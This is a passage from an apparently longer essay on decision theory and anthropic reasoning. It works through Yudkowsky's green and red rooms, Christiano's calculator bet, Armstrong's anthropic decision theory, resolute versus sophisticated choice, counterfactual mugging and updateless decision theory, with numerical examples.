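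Kendiukhov concludes that whether a scoring rule is coherent depends on how the agent plans. An agent that applies Buchak's rule afresh after each observation may abandon its plan and lose money for certain. If the agent instead foresees every choice it will face, uses the same rule to pick a complete plan, and carries that plan out, no series of trades can leave it worse off in every case than if it had refused them all.

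## Whether updating or double counting causes the conflict

An agent can abandon its own plan even when no predictor is involved and every agent maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky devised a case in which copies that update on what they see accept a deal they would all have rejected beforehand. Some theorists blame the update. Others think the update is correct and the copies make their mistake afterwards, when each one treats the same payoff as the result of its own choice.

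### The green and red rooms

An experimenter makes 20 copies of a sleeping agent and tosses a fair coin (Yudkowsky used an unknown binary digit of pi). On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a deal, and carries it out only if they all say yes. The deal gives 1 to each copy in a green room and takes 3 from each copy in a red room. Every copy wants to maximize the total across all copies. If the deal goes ahead, that total is 18 − 6 = 12 on heads and 2 − 54 = −52 on tails.

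Before the toss, the policy of saying yes has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −20, and refusing has a value of 0. A copy that then wakes in a green room had a 90 per cent chance of seeing green if the coin landed heads and a 10 per cent chance if it landed tails, so conditionalisation raises its probability of heads to 0.9. Halfers and thirders agree on this, since there are 20 copies either way. If the copy assumes that the others in green rooms will answer as it does, it calculates the expected value of yes as 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.6 and accepts.

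Yudkowsky first suspected that the copy was counting its green-room companions twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. He found that the conflict remains even when no copy has a personal stake. Suppose the copies care only about paperclips, and accepting the deal creates one on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected gain from accepting is −1 paperclip before the update and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 after it.

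The conflict doesn't require copies either. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replaced them with ordinary people, and *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* discusses a simple version. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them do. If the deciders all say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree it gets nothing. Before the toss, "yea" has an expected value of $550, so the group should plan to say "nay". But someone who learns that she is a decider gives tails a probability of 0.9, which raises the expected value of "yea" to $910.

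A commenter there points out that nine of the ten people will guess the coin correctly from their own status. The tenth will be misled, and has an even chance of being the only one who decides. Each person is therefore 90 per cent likely to be right about the coin, but the group has only a 50 per cent chance of the better payoff from "yea".

### How each position answers

An agent that follows UDT, or FDT in its published form, keeps the prior's even odds. At those odds the deal is worth −20, so the agent refuses it. A more cautious rule than expected utility doesn't change this. With Buchak's squared weights, an updateless agent values accepting at −52 + (1/2)² × 64 = −36.

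An agent that updates first and then chooses its algorithm's output calculates an expected value of 5.6 and accepts, and so does an evidential agent that updates in the ordinary way. Both assign heads a probability of 90 per cent and treat their answer as settling what every copy in a green room says.

A causal agent considers only its own vote. Suppose each copy in a green room says yes with probability q, so that the ex ante value of the policy is 6q¹⁸ − 26q². One copy's vote matters only if all the others in green rooms say yes, which has probability q¹⁷ on heads and q on tails. Generalised thirding makes heads 90 per cent likely, so voting yes gains

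0.9 × 12q¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52q = 10.8q¹⁷ − 5.2q.

Three policies are stable:

| Probability of saying yes | Causal gain from voting yes | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 0.955 | 0 | −21.1 |
| 1 | 5.6 | −20 |

The list includes the best policy, as the theorem about CDT and thirding guarantees, but it also includes the worst. A copy that expects the others to refuse is indifferent, because its own vote can't make the deal go ahead. Yudkowsky considered adding a fine for disagreement, which would give this copy a reason to refuse and would give a copy that expects the others to accept another reason to accept.

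The 5.6 in the last row correctly measures the effect of one copy's vote when the other 19 will always accept. Suppose that one copy resolves to refuse whenever it wakes in a green room. It then blocks the deal 90 per cent of the time on heads, when the deal is good, and only 10 per cent of the time on tails. The ex ante value falls from −20 to 0.5 × 0.1 × 12 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 52 = −22.8, so a copy in a green room should accept if the others will. The error is to treat 5.6 as the value of everyone's voting yes.

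In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Neal discusses the claim that standard probability and decision theory give the wrong result here, and notes that one writer responded by abandoning standard probability theory. A less drastic response, suggested in the discussion below Neal's post, is to let the copies randomise. In a variant also discussed there, one yes is enough for the deal to go ahead. The best policy is then to say yes about 4.5 per cent of the time, because somebody is more likely to say yes when 18 copies are voting than when two are. Evaluated beforehand, this policy has an expected value of about 1.1, compared with 0 for always refusing. A causal agent that has updated to 0.9 is indifferent between yes and no at exactly this probability, so it has no reason to depart from the best policy.

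### One deal or many

Whether the updated figure of 5.6 agrees with the plan depends on how many deals the copies in green rooms are deciding. Suppose the experimenter picks one copy from the green rooms at random, tells it that it was picked, and lets it decide for everyone. A given copy in a green room has a 1/18 chance of being picked on heads and a 1/2 chance on tails. Seeing green raised the odds of heads to nine to one, but being picked brings them back to even, because 9 × 1/18 equals 1 × 1/2. The copy therefore refuses the deal after updating on everything it knows.

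Suppose instead that each copy in a green room decides about a separate deal, which gains 12 on heads or loses 52 on tails. If they all accept, 18 deals go ahead on heads and two on tails, so accepting is the best policy.

| Who decides | Ex ante value of accepting | Value to a copy that has updated |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, picked at random and told | −20 | −20 |
| Each copy in a green room, about its own deal | +56 | +5.6 |
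| All copies in green rooms, about one deal | −20 | +5.6 if it takes credit for the whole result |

In the second row, 5.6 is one tenth of 56 because ten copies on average wake in green rooms. In the last row, the copy uses the same 5.6 although only one deal is on offer. This is the main evidence that double counting causes the conflict, since ordinary updating agrees with the plan in both of the other cases.

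### Dividing responsibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies should share responsibility for the joint result. On heads, each of the 18 deciders would count 1/18 of the gain as its own doing, and on tails each of the two would count half of the loss. A copy that has updated then values accepting at

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −2,

and refuses. This is the ex ante value of −20 divided among an average of ten deciders.

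Stuart Armstrong's *Correlated decision making* (2009) turned this into a general rule. If a payoff requires N linked decisions, each decider counts as having contributed 1/N of it. Armstrong then adds the contributions of all possible deciders, weighting each by the probability that the decider exists. For the green rooms, the sum is [18 × (12/18) + 2 × (−52/2)]/2 = −20.

A commenter objected that the equal shares are unnecessary, since one could assign the whole result to the copy in the lowest-numbered green room. A copy that doesn't know its room number would have a 1/18 chance of being responsible on heads and a 1/2 chance on tails, and would still get −2. Any shares that add up to one give the same total, so the commenter thought "responsibility" only made the calculation longer. Armstrong agreed that the divisions are equivalent and said he had picked the simplest. He also accepted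 that his method has no advantage over UDT if UDT gives the same answers, though some people may find his method easier to understand.

The one-eighteenth shares don't describe what each vote causes, because when everyone else votes yes, a single vote decides the whole deal. A defender of the shares can reply that an evidential agent considers what happens if all the linked copies vote yes, rather than what its own vote causes. If each copy then counts the entire result as its own, the total is 18 times what happened.

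### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano's calculator bet, which DiGiovanni (2024) discusses in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, separates the two places where evidence enters. An agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 1/2. It checks X on a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1 per cent of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. X is now 99 per cent likely to be true, so the bet appears to lose $9.01 on average (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000).

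Christiano shows that an agent will nevertheless accept under four assumptions:

- It wants to maximise the total winnings of all its copies.
- The universe is so large that many copies, say N of them, face the same decision.
- It treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty.
- It updates on what it sees and then chooses by EDT.

All N copies check the same statement, but their calculators fail independently. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if they all bet they win 0.99N dollars between them. If X is false, only 0.01N see "true", and together they lose 10N dollars. The agent has updated to 99 per cent, so it values betting at

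0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ 0.88N dollars.

The calculator's reading has affected this calculation twice. It raised the odds of X from 1:1 to 99:1, and then it made the group of winners 99 times as large as the group of losers. The agent therefore bets as if the odds were 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

Suppose the bookmaker also offers the copies whose calculators show "false" a bet at the same stakes that X is false. If every copy accepts, 0.99N of them win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, so together they lose 9.01N dollars whether or not X is true. An evidential agent that treats the two groups' choices as linked will notice this and refuse. But if only the copies that see "true" get an offer, there is no second group whose choices the agent can link to its own, so it doesn't have this reason to refuse.

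Removing either step solves the problem, and Christiano removes the first, updating. If the agent keeps its prior of 1/2, betting is worth 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N dollars, so it refuses. It would bet if it stood to lose less than $99 for each dollar it could win, which are the right odds for a calculator that is 99 per cent reliable. Christiano concludes that updating describes part of an evidential agent's expected-utility calculation, so the agent shouldn't also update beforehand. He thinks the second step is unavoidable for anyone who accepts EDT and cares about all the copies.

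A causal agent skips the second step because it counts only its own bet. It updates to 99 per cent, values the bet at −9.01 dollars and refuses.

### Anthropic decision theory

When either of two repairs leads to the same choice, we can't tell from the choice which repair was needed. Armstrong (2017) bases a theory on this in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a revision of work he first circulated in 2011. He notes that an evidential halfer generally acts like a causal thirder, so nobody can infer either agent's beliefs from its behaviour alone. An agent's choice also depends on how much responsibility it takes for a joint decision. In the green rooms, a probability of 0.9 with an eighteenth of the credit has the same weight as a probability of 0.1 with half the credit, so an agent that divides credit this way makes the same choice as one that assigns even odds and takes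 full credit in both cases.

What the copies value also matters. In Armstrong's example, Sleeping Beauty can buy a coupon for £x each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

| What Beauty wants to maximise | Ex ante value of buying at each waking | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| The total for all her wakings | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
| The average over her wakings | ½ × (1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x | 1/2 |

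The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although both give the coin even odds. The second Beauty's price also depends on whom she includes in her average. If she averages over her wakings and one other person, she will pay at most 4/7, and this limit approaches 2/3 as she includes more people. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem for halfers, whose probabilities change with the class of observers they think they might have been.

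The most a selfish copy will pay depends on which copies it cares about. A copy that cares only about its own body will pay up to 2/3, while one that also cares about whichever copy would have woken on heads will pay up to 1/2.

Anthropic decision theory therefore assigns no self-locating probabilities. It uses the ordinary probabilities of the coin, the agent's values and what Armstrong calls "linkings". A linking restricts the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. For example, if two copies in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will act alike, both cooperate and the belief is self-confirming. If they both believe that they will act in opposite ways, both defect and the belief is false. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises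 expected utility given that linking.

In the green rooms, "we will all answer alike" is such a linking. The agent values accepting at −20, so it refuses without needing to decide how likely heads is.

Armstrong also applies the theory to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is nearly certain that the universe is large because a large universe would contain more observers like him. Suppose a small universe would contain one such philosopher and a large one a trillion trillion. If he cares about all of them equally, he should bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many philosophers will win the bet if the universe is large. If he cares only about himself, he should bet at even odds. Armstrong thinks neither choice is strange once the philosopher's values are clear.

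The theory is less definite about agents that are not identical. They may have several self-confirming linkings and disagree about which is best, and Armstrong leaves this bargaining problem open. Even CDT corresponds to a self-confirming linking, in which each agent treats the other's decision as independent of its own. Armstrong (2016) argues more generally in *Anthropics* that debates about self-locating belief pay too much attention to probability and too little to whether the copies regard their decisions as linked.

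Differences in values can also explain some apparent conflicts between a plan and a later choice. *Outlawing anthropics*, a reply to Yudkowsky's problem, suggests that the agent before the experiment and the agents in the rooms have different utility functions. If each copy wants money only for itself, the deal is worth −1 to it beforehand, but once it is in a green room, the deal is certain to earn it 1. It changes its mind because it no longer cares what happens in the red rooms. This explanation doesn't cover the paperclip version, where every copy wants the same thing throughout.

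### Should beliefs depend on the choice rule?

DiGiovanni defends ordinary updating with EDT, the combination that accepts the calculator bet. As in his case against updatelessness, he holds that an agent that had no chance to bind itself beforehand should act on its present beliefs, even if its betting odds then differ from the calculator's reliability.

DiGiovanni also objects that how an update combines with a decision theory is no reason to give it up. Many people are unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct. If they must update in the ordinary way under CDT but not under EDT, their confidence in a mathematical statement will depend partly on their opinion of the two theories. It might also have to depend on whether they are selfish. He knows of no other subject where beliefs ought to work like this.

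A commenter compares the dispute to two recipes for purple paint. One adds the red before the blue and the other adds it afterwards, and anyone who follows both gets the wrong colour. In the commenter's view, the agent can likewise double the probability of tails or the payoff on tails, but not both. DiGiovanni replies that the comparison fails because a rule of belief and a rule of choice have different purposes.

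His argument is stronger about belief than about betting. Under double halving, an agent whose calculator shows "true" gives X a probability of 99 per cent if it is the only one with a calculator, and about 61 per cent if 100 copies have one. With many more copies, the probability stays near 1/2, because somebody sees "true" whether or not X is true. EDT turns all of these probabilities into sensible bets, but it is odd for a person's confidence in a calculator's answer to depend on how many distant duplicates have one too. This oddity gives the agent a reason to keep the 99 per cent as a belief, but no reason to multiply it by the number of copies that share its evidence.

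### Which combinations avoid the error

Double halving also stops working in the green rooms if the experimenter paints a different number on each door. Without numbers, a copy learns only that someone sees green, which is certain whether the coin lands heads or tails. It keeps even odds, values accepting at −20 and refuses. With numbers, a copy in green room 7 learns that room 7 is green, which is nine times as likely on heads, so it raises its probability of heads to 0.9. If it still treats the other green rooms' answers as linked to its own, it values accepting at 5.6 and accepts. The same thing happens to Psy-Kosh's ten people, who all know who they are. Conitzer's Dutch book also relies on this weakness.

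| Beliefs | Choice | Green rooms | Numbered green rooms | Calculator bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | CDT | Accepting and refusing both stable | Both stable | Refuses |
| Ordinary updating | EDT with full credit | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ordinary updating | EDT with divided credit | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Double halving | EDT with full credit | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
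| No updating | UDT, choosing whole policies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

When the number of deciding occasions varies, the top row holds only if the agent is also a thirder, as in the absent-minded driver problem. Johannes Treutlein calls combining halfing with CDT questionable because it departs from the ex ante rational policy.

Ordinary updating can therefore be part of a method that gets these cases right, but dividing the credit cancels its effect on the choice. When the copy sees green, it multiplies the odds of heads by nine, then divides by nine because nine times as many deciders share the result if the coin landed heads. An agent that never updated would rank the options the same way. The update still gives the copy an accurate belief, since over many runs nine in ten of the copies that see green are in runs where the coin landed heads. It also affects the choice when the copies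 have separate deals.

Someone who blames updating can describe the same error as ignoring the cases in which the copy wakes in a red room. Before the experiment, each copy has an even chance of waking in a green room. The green-room cases contribute 0.45 × 12 − 0.05 × 52 = 2.8 to the ex ante value of accepting, and the red-room cases contribute 0.05 × 12 − 0.45 × 52 = −22.8. A copy that conditions on green leaves out the red-room loss, even though its choice is still tied to that loss because other copies in green rooms make the same decision in those cases.

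The green rooms case can't settle whether updating or double counting better explains the conflict, because both coin results remain possible after a copy sees green, and dividing credit for the decision among the copies accounts for the neglected loss. Dividing the credit changes nothing in counterfactual mugging, because the agent that Omega asks to pay is the only one deciding and has already ruled out the world in which Omega would have rewarded it.

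## Whether payoffs in ruled-out worlds should count

An agent that has seen heads in counterfactual mugging knows that it will get nothing in return for paying $100, and that an agent disposed to pay had a higher expected payoff before the toss. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether the agent should pay.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Theorists who study choice over time distinguish three ways an agent can handle a plan that it will later want to abandon. A naive agent picks the plan it now likes best and reconsiders at every step, without foreseeing that it will change its mind. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best of the plans it would carry out. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best and sticks to it. Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in a 1990 book.

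The three can differ even when there is no predictor. For example, suppose an agent that follows Buchak's cautious rule with squared weights can either accept 9 for certain or enter a game that begins with a fair coin toss. Heads pays 10. On tails, the agent chooses between 10 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 60 or nothing.

Before the toss, the plan of taking the 10 on tails guarantees 10. The plan of gambling on tails yields nothing with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and 60 with probability 1/4, so the agent values it at

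(3/4)² × 10 + (1/4)² × 50 = 8.75.

The agent's first choice is therefore to enter and play safe. But once the coin has landed tails, the gamble is worth (1/2)² × 60 = 15 to the agent, so it would rather gamble than take the 10.

| Agent | First choice | Choice on tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, planning to take the 10 | Gambles | 8.75 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 9 | None | 9 |
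| Resolute | Enters, planning to take the 10 | Takes the 10 | 10 |

If the agent maximised the expected payoff instead, it would want to gamble both before and after the toss, and all three methods would lead to the same choices.

Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents can choose differently when they face a predictor, even if they all maximise expected utility. Suppose that Omega, before tossing the coin, offers $200 to anyone who would rather not play. A naive causal agent turns the money down because the policy of paying is worth $4,950. But if the coin lands heads, it refuses to pay. Omega would have predicted this, so the agent gains nothing on tails either. A sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to pay, so it takes the $200. A resolute agent plays, pays when asked, and gains $4,950 on average.

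### What each kind of agent loses

A trader can exploit the naive agent with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays 10 on heads and gives it the gamble on tails. For a fee of 1, the trader offers to replace the ticket with a guaranteed 10. The agent accepts because it values the ticket at 8.75 and would have 9 for certain after the fee. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to swap the guaranteed 10 for the gamble, for another fee of 1. The agent accepts again because it values the resulting 58 or −2 at −2 + (1/2)² × 60 = 13. Compared with keeping the ticket, it loses 1 on heads (9 instead of 10) and 2 on tails (58 instead of 60, or −2 instead of 0).

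A sophisticated agent avoids the pump because it sees the second trade coming and refuses the first. But in the original game it still settles for 9 when it could have had 10 however the coin landed. It would give up as much as 1 to have the gamble removed, because it can't trust itself to turn it down.

A resolute agent gets the 10 and avoids the pump, since it makes the first trade and declines the second. But on tails it takes 10 even though it would rather have the gamble. Defenders of resoluteness can point out that resolute agents do better by a standard that all three agents accepted at the start. That is a good reason to become resolute before the toss, but it doesn't explain why 10 is the better choice afterwards.

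One answer is that the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that on tails it wants the 10. It then isn't acting against its preferences, although a critic may wonder why having made a plan should make a gamble less attractive. Another answer is that the agent never valued the gamble separately. It valued the whole prospect, including the 10 it would have received on heads, and on that basis playing safe is still worth 10 and gambling 8.75. On this view the resolute agent has a good reason when it chooses, but the reason depends on a payoff it knows it will not get.

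Schwarz describes a variant of Newcomb's problem, adapted from Arif Ahmed, in which an attractive form of causal decision theory makes it rational to choose a plan in advance but not to carry it out. Causal decision theorists therefore can't dismiss the whole difficulty as a defect of Buchak's rule.

### Plans that nobody made

Resolute choice requires a plan, and in Nesov's original story the agent hears of the game too late to make one, so a resolute agent may refuse to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it needs no earlier plan. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", published in 2010, is close to the updateless approach. His agent does what it would have bound itself to do if it had had the chance.

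The two ideas also diverge when an agent made a poor plan. Suppose it misheard the prize as $50. Paying then seemed to lose $25 on average, so it planned to refuse. After the toss, Omega corrects the mistake. An agent whose only principle is to keep its plans still refuses, while an updateless agent pays. Most defenders of resolute choice would presumably let the agent revise a plan based on a mistake, but then they must say what the revised plan should be now that the coin has landed.

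An updateless theorist faces a similar question about which prior to use. Paying is the better policy by the probabilities the agent held a minute before the toss, but refusing is better by those it held a minute after seeing the result. If the agent had made a plan before the toss, that would be some reason to use the earlier probabilities. Without a plan, the theorist needs another reason. The need is greatest for an agent built after the toss and immediately told that the coin landed heads. It was never uncertain about the coin, so its prior describes only what it would have believed without the evidence.

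### What Ghirardato's axioms require

Dai's post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* connects this dispute to the axioms from which Ghirardato derived expected utility and Bayes' rule together. They make it possible to work out what an agent must give up if it pays Omega. Compare its two policies with a third act, which loses $100 on heads and wins nothing on tails. The agent starts with $100, so its final balances are:

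| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Lose $100 on heads for nothing | 0 | 100 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers refusing to losing the money for nothing. These two acts have the same outcome on tails, so by dynamic consistency the agent must still prefer refusing once it has seen heads. Paying and losing the money for nothing have the same outcome on heads, so by consequentialism the agent must be indifferent between them once it has seen heads. If its preferences are transitive, it must then prefer refusing to paying.

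An updateless agent rejects the second step. It ranks acts after heads as it did before the toss, so it prefers paying to losing the money for nothing, even though both now have the same outcome. Updatelessness therefore keeps dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism.

A defender of paying could also argue that the agent needs to rank only the two policies open to it. Savage's theory requires it to rank other acts too, including one that loses the $100 on heads without winning the prize on tails. The agent cannot perform that act, because Omega gives the prize to anyone who would pay. On the defender's view, neither axiom bears on the choice, because the two available policies have different outcomes on both heads and tails. The agent could then pay without violating either axiom, but Ghirardato's argument for Bayes' rule would no longer apply, as with the two transparent boxes.

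How much it matters to give up consequentialism depends on what the axioms are for. If dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayesian updating, as Hanany and Klibanoff hold, there is little reason to update when doing so would overturn the plan. But Galanis observes that backward induction and dynamic programming depend on both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. An agent using these methods makes each late decision without considering the branches that led elsewhere, so an agent that cares about those branches can't use them in general. For agents without a single prior, *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Asano and Kojima, 2018) instead replaces dynamic consistency with two weaker axioms.

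Whether an agent violates consequentialism also depends on what the description of an outcome includes. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, imagines that you are about to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara and must decide whether to slam the door. You would slam it if you believed she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and leave quietly otherwise. If outcomes include only what people do, your preference depends on something other than outcomes, so you violate consequentialism. If they also include what Barbara would have done, you care only about outcomes and count as a consequentialist.

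An agent could describe paying Omega in the same way. "I lost $100, and would have won $10,000 on tails" is then a different outcome from "I lost $100 for nothing", and the agent may prefer the first. A critic can accept that this preference is coherent without sharing it, and the disagreement is then about what is worth caring about rather than about consistency. What Barbara would have done matters to you because it shows what your friend thinks of you, but it is less clear why anyone should want to have been eligible for a prize that was never awarded.

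### Caring about worlds that are not actual

Some people would pay because they care about the world where the coin lands tails. They may think that all possible worlds are equally real, or that only one is actual but what happens in the others still matters. Either way, gaining $10,000 in that world outweighs losing $100 in this one. Someone who cares only about the actual world doesn't have this reason to pay. People also seem to care more about the person they happen to be, a preference that Dai's utility function can't easily express.

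The reason to pay is strongest when the other outcome also happens somewhere. Suppose the universe is so large that an exact copy of the agent plays the same game far away, and its coin lands tails. If both would pay on heads, the agent loses $100 and the copy gains $10,000, for a total gain of $9,900. An agent that has updated on heads will still pay if it recognizes the logical link and cares about its copy. But the copy it helps exists, so the agent doesn't need to care about worlds that aren't actual.

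Omega could also replace the coin with a binary digit of pi that nobody has computed. It asks for money if the digit is 0 and awards the prize if the digit is 1. Before learning the digit, the agent gives each value a probability of 1/2, so the policy of paying is worth as much as it was with the coin. Then Omega proves that the digit is 0. The digit is not 1 in any possible world, so there is nobody in such a world for the agent to help. An agent that still pays must be acting on the consequences of a mathematical falsehood, which concern for other possible worlds can't explain.

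### Suspecting that one is the simulation

A causal agent that suspects it is Omega's simulation has a more ordinary reason to pay, and it doesn't need an even chance of being one. If it gives that possibility probability s, and wants the real agent to have the money, it expects to gain

s × 10,000 − (1 − s) × 100

dollars by paying, which is positive whenever s is above 1/101. A suspicion of just one per cent is therefore enough.

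The agent can't reasonably suspect that it is a simulation, though, if Omega predicts by other means, such as proving a theorem about the agent's program without running it. The payoffs and the accuracy of the prediction are unchanged, but a causal agent that knows there is no simulation refuses.

Some theorists have tried to extend the argument to this case. The agent that Omega reasons about would, if it existed, conclude from its experiences that it was real. It would then refuse to pay, and the actual agent would miss the prize on tails. Since both reason in the same way, the theorists argue, the actual agent shouldn't rely on that conclusion either. A critic can reply that a program nobody runs has no experiences, so anyone who has experiences can be sure they aren't one. The theorists are right that this inference loses money when one adds up its results over heads and tails, but their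 argument gives a person who has seen heads no reason to add up both.

### Updatelessness as commitment

On one account of updatelessness, an agent resolves today to act in every future situation as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. This resolution covers even games the agent has never heard of, about which it could not make a specific promise. When Omega arrives with bad news, the agent pays because of the resolution. It doesn't have to believe in other worlds or think that paying is rational. On this view, decision theory determines which acts are rational, and a separate theory of commitment determines which irrational acts are worth binding oneself to in advance.

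This account makes some of the odder recommendations of updateless theories easier to understand. In MacAskill's case of the two boxes, an agent that takes the box with the bomb is keeping a resolution that was almost certain to save it $100, and has been extremely unlucky. We can understand the agent as keeping its word despite terrible consequences, without thinking that it is confused about what the bomb will do.

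But the account works only for agents that had the opportunity to commit themselves, and an agent built after the toss never had one. A causal agent also has no reason to extend its resolution to games in which the predictor acted before the agent made it. Any argument that these agents should pay anyway must rest on what they would have resolved, but a resolution they never made does not bind them.

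Even an agent that resolved to pay may still be able to refuse. People sometimes get up early just because they decided to the night before, so a resolution can be effective without a contract or a device. If the resolution is fully effective, the agent pays and has nothing left to decide. Otherwise, it must decide whether to honour the resolution after seeing heads. Its earlier reason for making an effective resolution then gives it no further reason to pay, unless it values loyalty to its earlier self for its own sake.

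### Being an agent that does well

Another reason to pay is that agents who pay do better than agents who don't. This is plainly true if Omega repeats the game. Suppose an agent plays ten games, each with a fresh toss. A single tails earns the payer enough to cover its payments in the other nine, so paying leaves it worse off than refusing only if all ten tosses land heads, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. If Omega bases its later predictions on the agent's earlier choices, even a causal agent may pay for the sake of its reputation.

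Nesov's Omega, however, never returns, so an agent that pays on heads ends up $100 poorer than one that refuses. The payer does better only on average over heads and tails, although only one of them happened. That average matters to someone who hasn't yet learned the result, but once the coin is known to have landed heads, the claim that payers do better just restates the view that payoffs on tails still count.

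An engineer who designs an agent before the toss has a reason to make it pay, because she would receive whatever it earns. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction to the theory, gives another reason for AI systems. A dynamically inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself, which is inherently risky, so its designers might prefer a system that never acquires that incentive. Dai has said that what a person should do in counterfactual mugging is an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer, but he is more certain that people should build AI systems that pay.

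The engineer's reason for building an agent that pays Omega need not be the agent's reason for paying. She could build an agent that cares only whether its act scores highest under a fixed formula, and write her own probabilities into the formula. The agent would pay and be satisfied that it had done the right thing, without caring about the tails world. Its designer's aims would easily explain its behaviour. But someone who was not built this way, and is deciding whether to hand over $100, can't settle the matter by observing that an engineer would have profited from building her to pay.

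### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A different game seems to avoid the whole problem, because the agent that pays collects its reward in the actual world. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 however it lands. On heads, it awards $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. On tails, it awards $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega's predictions are always right, the agent's net gains are:

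| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

Always paying beats never paying by $9,900 whether the result is heads or tails. Someone who has seen heads can therefore wish she were the sort of person who always pays, even if she doesn't care what would have happened on tails. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, paying is better only on average.

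The agent still has to decide whether to pay. The two players are the agent as it is after heads and the agent as it would have been after tails. The game is called a prisoner's dilemma because refusing always looks $100 better if the other player's choice is held fixed. A causal agent treats Omega's prediction as settled and refuses. It also refuses after tails, so it gets nothing either way.

An evidential agent that has updated on heads may well pay, because it can treat its own payment as evidence that it would also have paid on tails. If paying raises the probability of this by more than one percentage point, the expected gain in prize money exceeds the $100. The same agent refuses in counterfactual mugging, where the only prize is on tails. An agent can therefore pay here without giving any weight to payoffs in a world it has ruled out.

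Newcomb's problem already shows that an agent can gain in the actual world by choosing an act that, with the prediction held fixed, costs it money. Causal theorists reply to both Newcomb's problem and the new game that Omega is rewarding irrational choices. In the new game, the prediction can also concern an input the agent never receives, which causes trouble for an agent that recognizes logical links but updates too soon. Suppose an agent conditions on heads and then selects the whole policy with the highest payoff. It selects "pay only on tails", expecting $10,000, and so refuses to pay. After tails, it would have conditioned on tails, selected "pay only on heads", and refused as well. Omega predicts this, so the agent gets nothing.

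Such an agent can fix its reasoning by choosing its policy before it updates on the coin flip, as UDT does. It can also update first and treat its choices after heads and after tails as linked, as the evidential agent does. The game is no reason to prefer the first fix to the second, so someone can consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

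## What an agent that does not update can learn

An agent that chooses its policy from a fixed prior can still react to evidence. In Dai's urn, such an agent predicted each ball as well as one that conditionalised, because its policy assigned a prediction to every sequence of colours. It can also learn what the urn contains. Suppose it gives equal weight to an urn in which nine balls in ten are red and one in which nine in ten are white, and it puts each ball back after drawing it. The best policy assigns red a probability of 0.5 on the first draw and 0.82 after one red ball. After many red balls this probability approaches 0.9, although the agent still gives each urn a weight of one half.

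A UDT agent can't revise the prior it uses to rank policies. An updating agent with a poor prior can often recover, because evidence against a false hypothesis reduces that hypothesis's influence on everything the agent does. For a UDT agent, a false hypothesis stops influencing a choice only if nothing under that hypothesis depends on the choice.

### Rewards in worlds the evidence rules out

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a "Lizard World" whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. Like the predictor No-mega, they richly reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega. The paper gives this world a prior probability of one half, but a much smaller prior can be enough to make the agent refuse. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the agent otherwise plays Omega's game, paying is worth 0.999 × 4,950 ≈ 4,945 dollars. The agent therefore refuses if the lizards' reward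 is worth more than about $4.9 million. It would still refuse after a century on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it doesn't update the prior on that evidence.

Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since someone convinced enough that a god will reward her after death for not eating apples will never eat one. He thought a reasonable prior would solve both problems, and that working out what our priors should be is a task for philosophy. Demski answered that an updating agent has other defences, because evidence can count against the god and the agent's designers can correct its estimates directly. Neither defence reduces the weight a UDT agent gives to the lizards.

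Another commenter pointed out that other worlds might punish refusal, and that the two kinds of world might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger. He still expected that, in many situations, an agent with a broad prior would act more for the sake of such worlds than on what it knows about its own.

### Learning what to value

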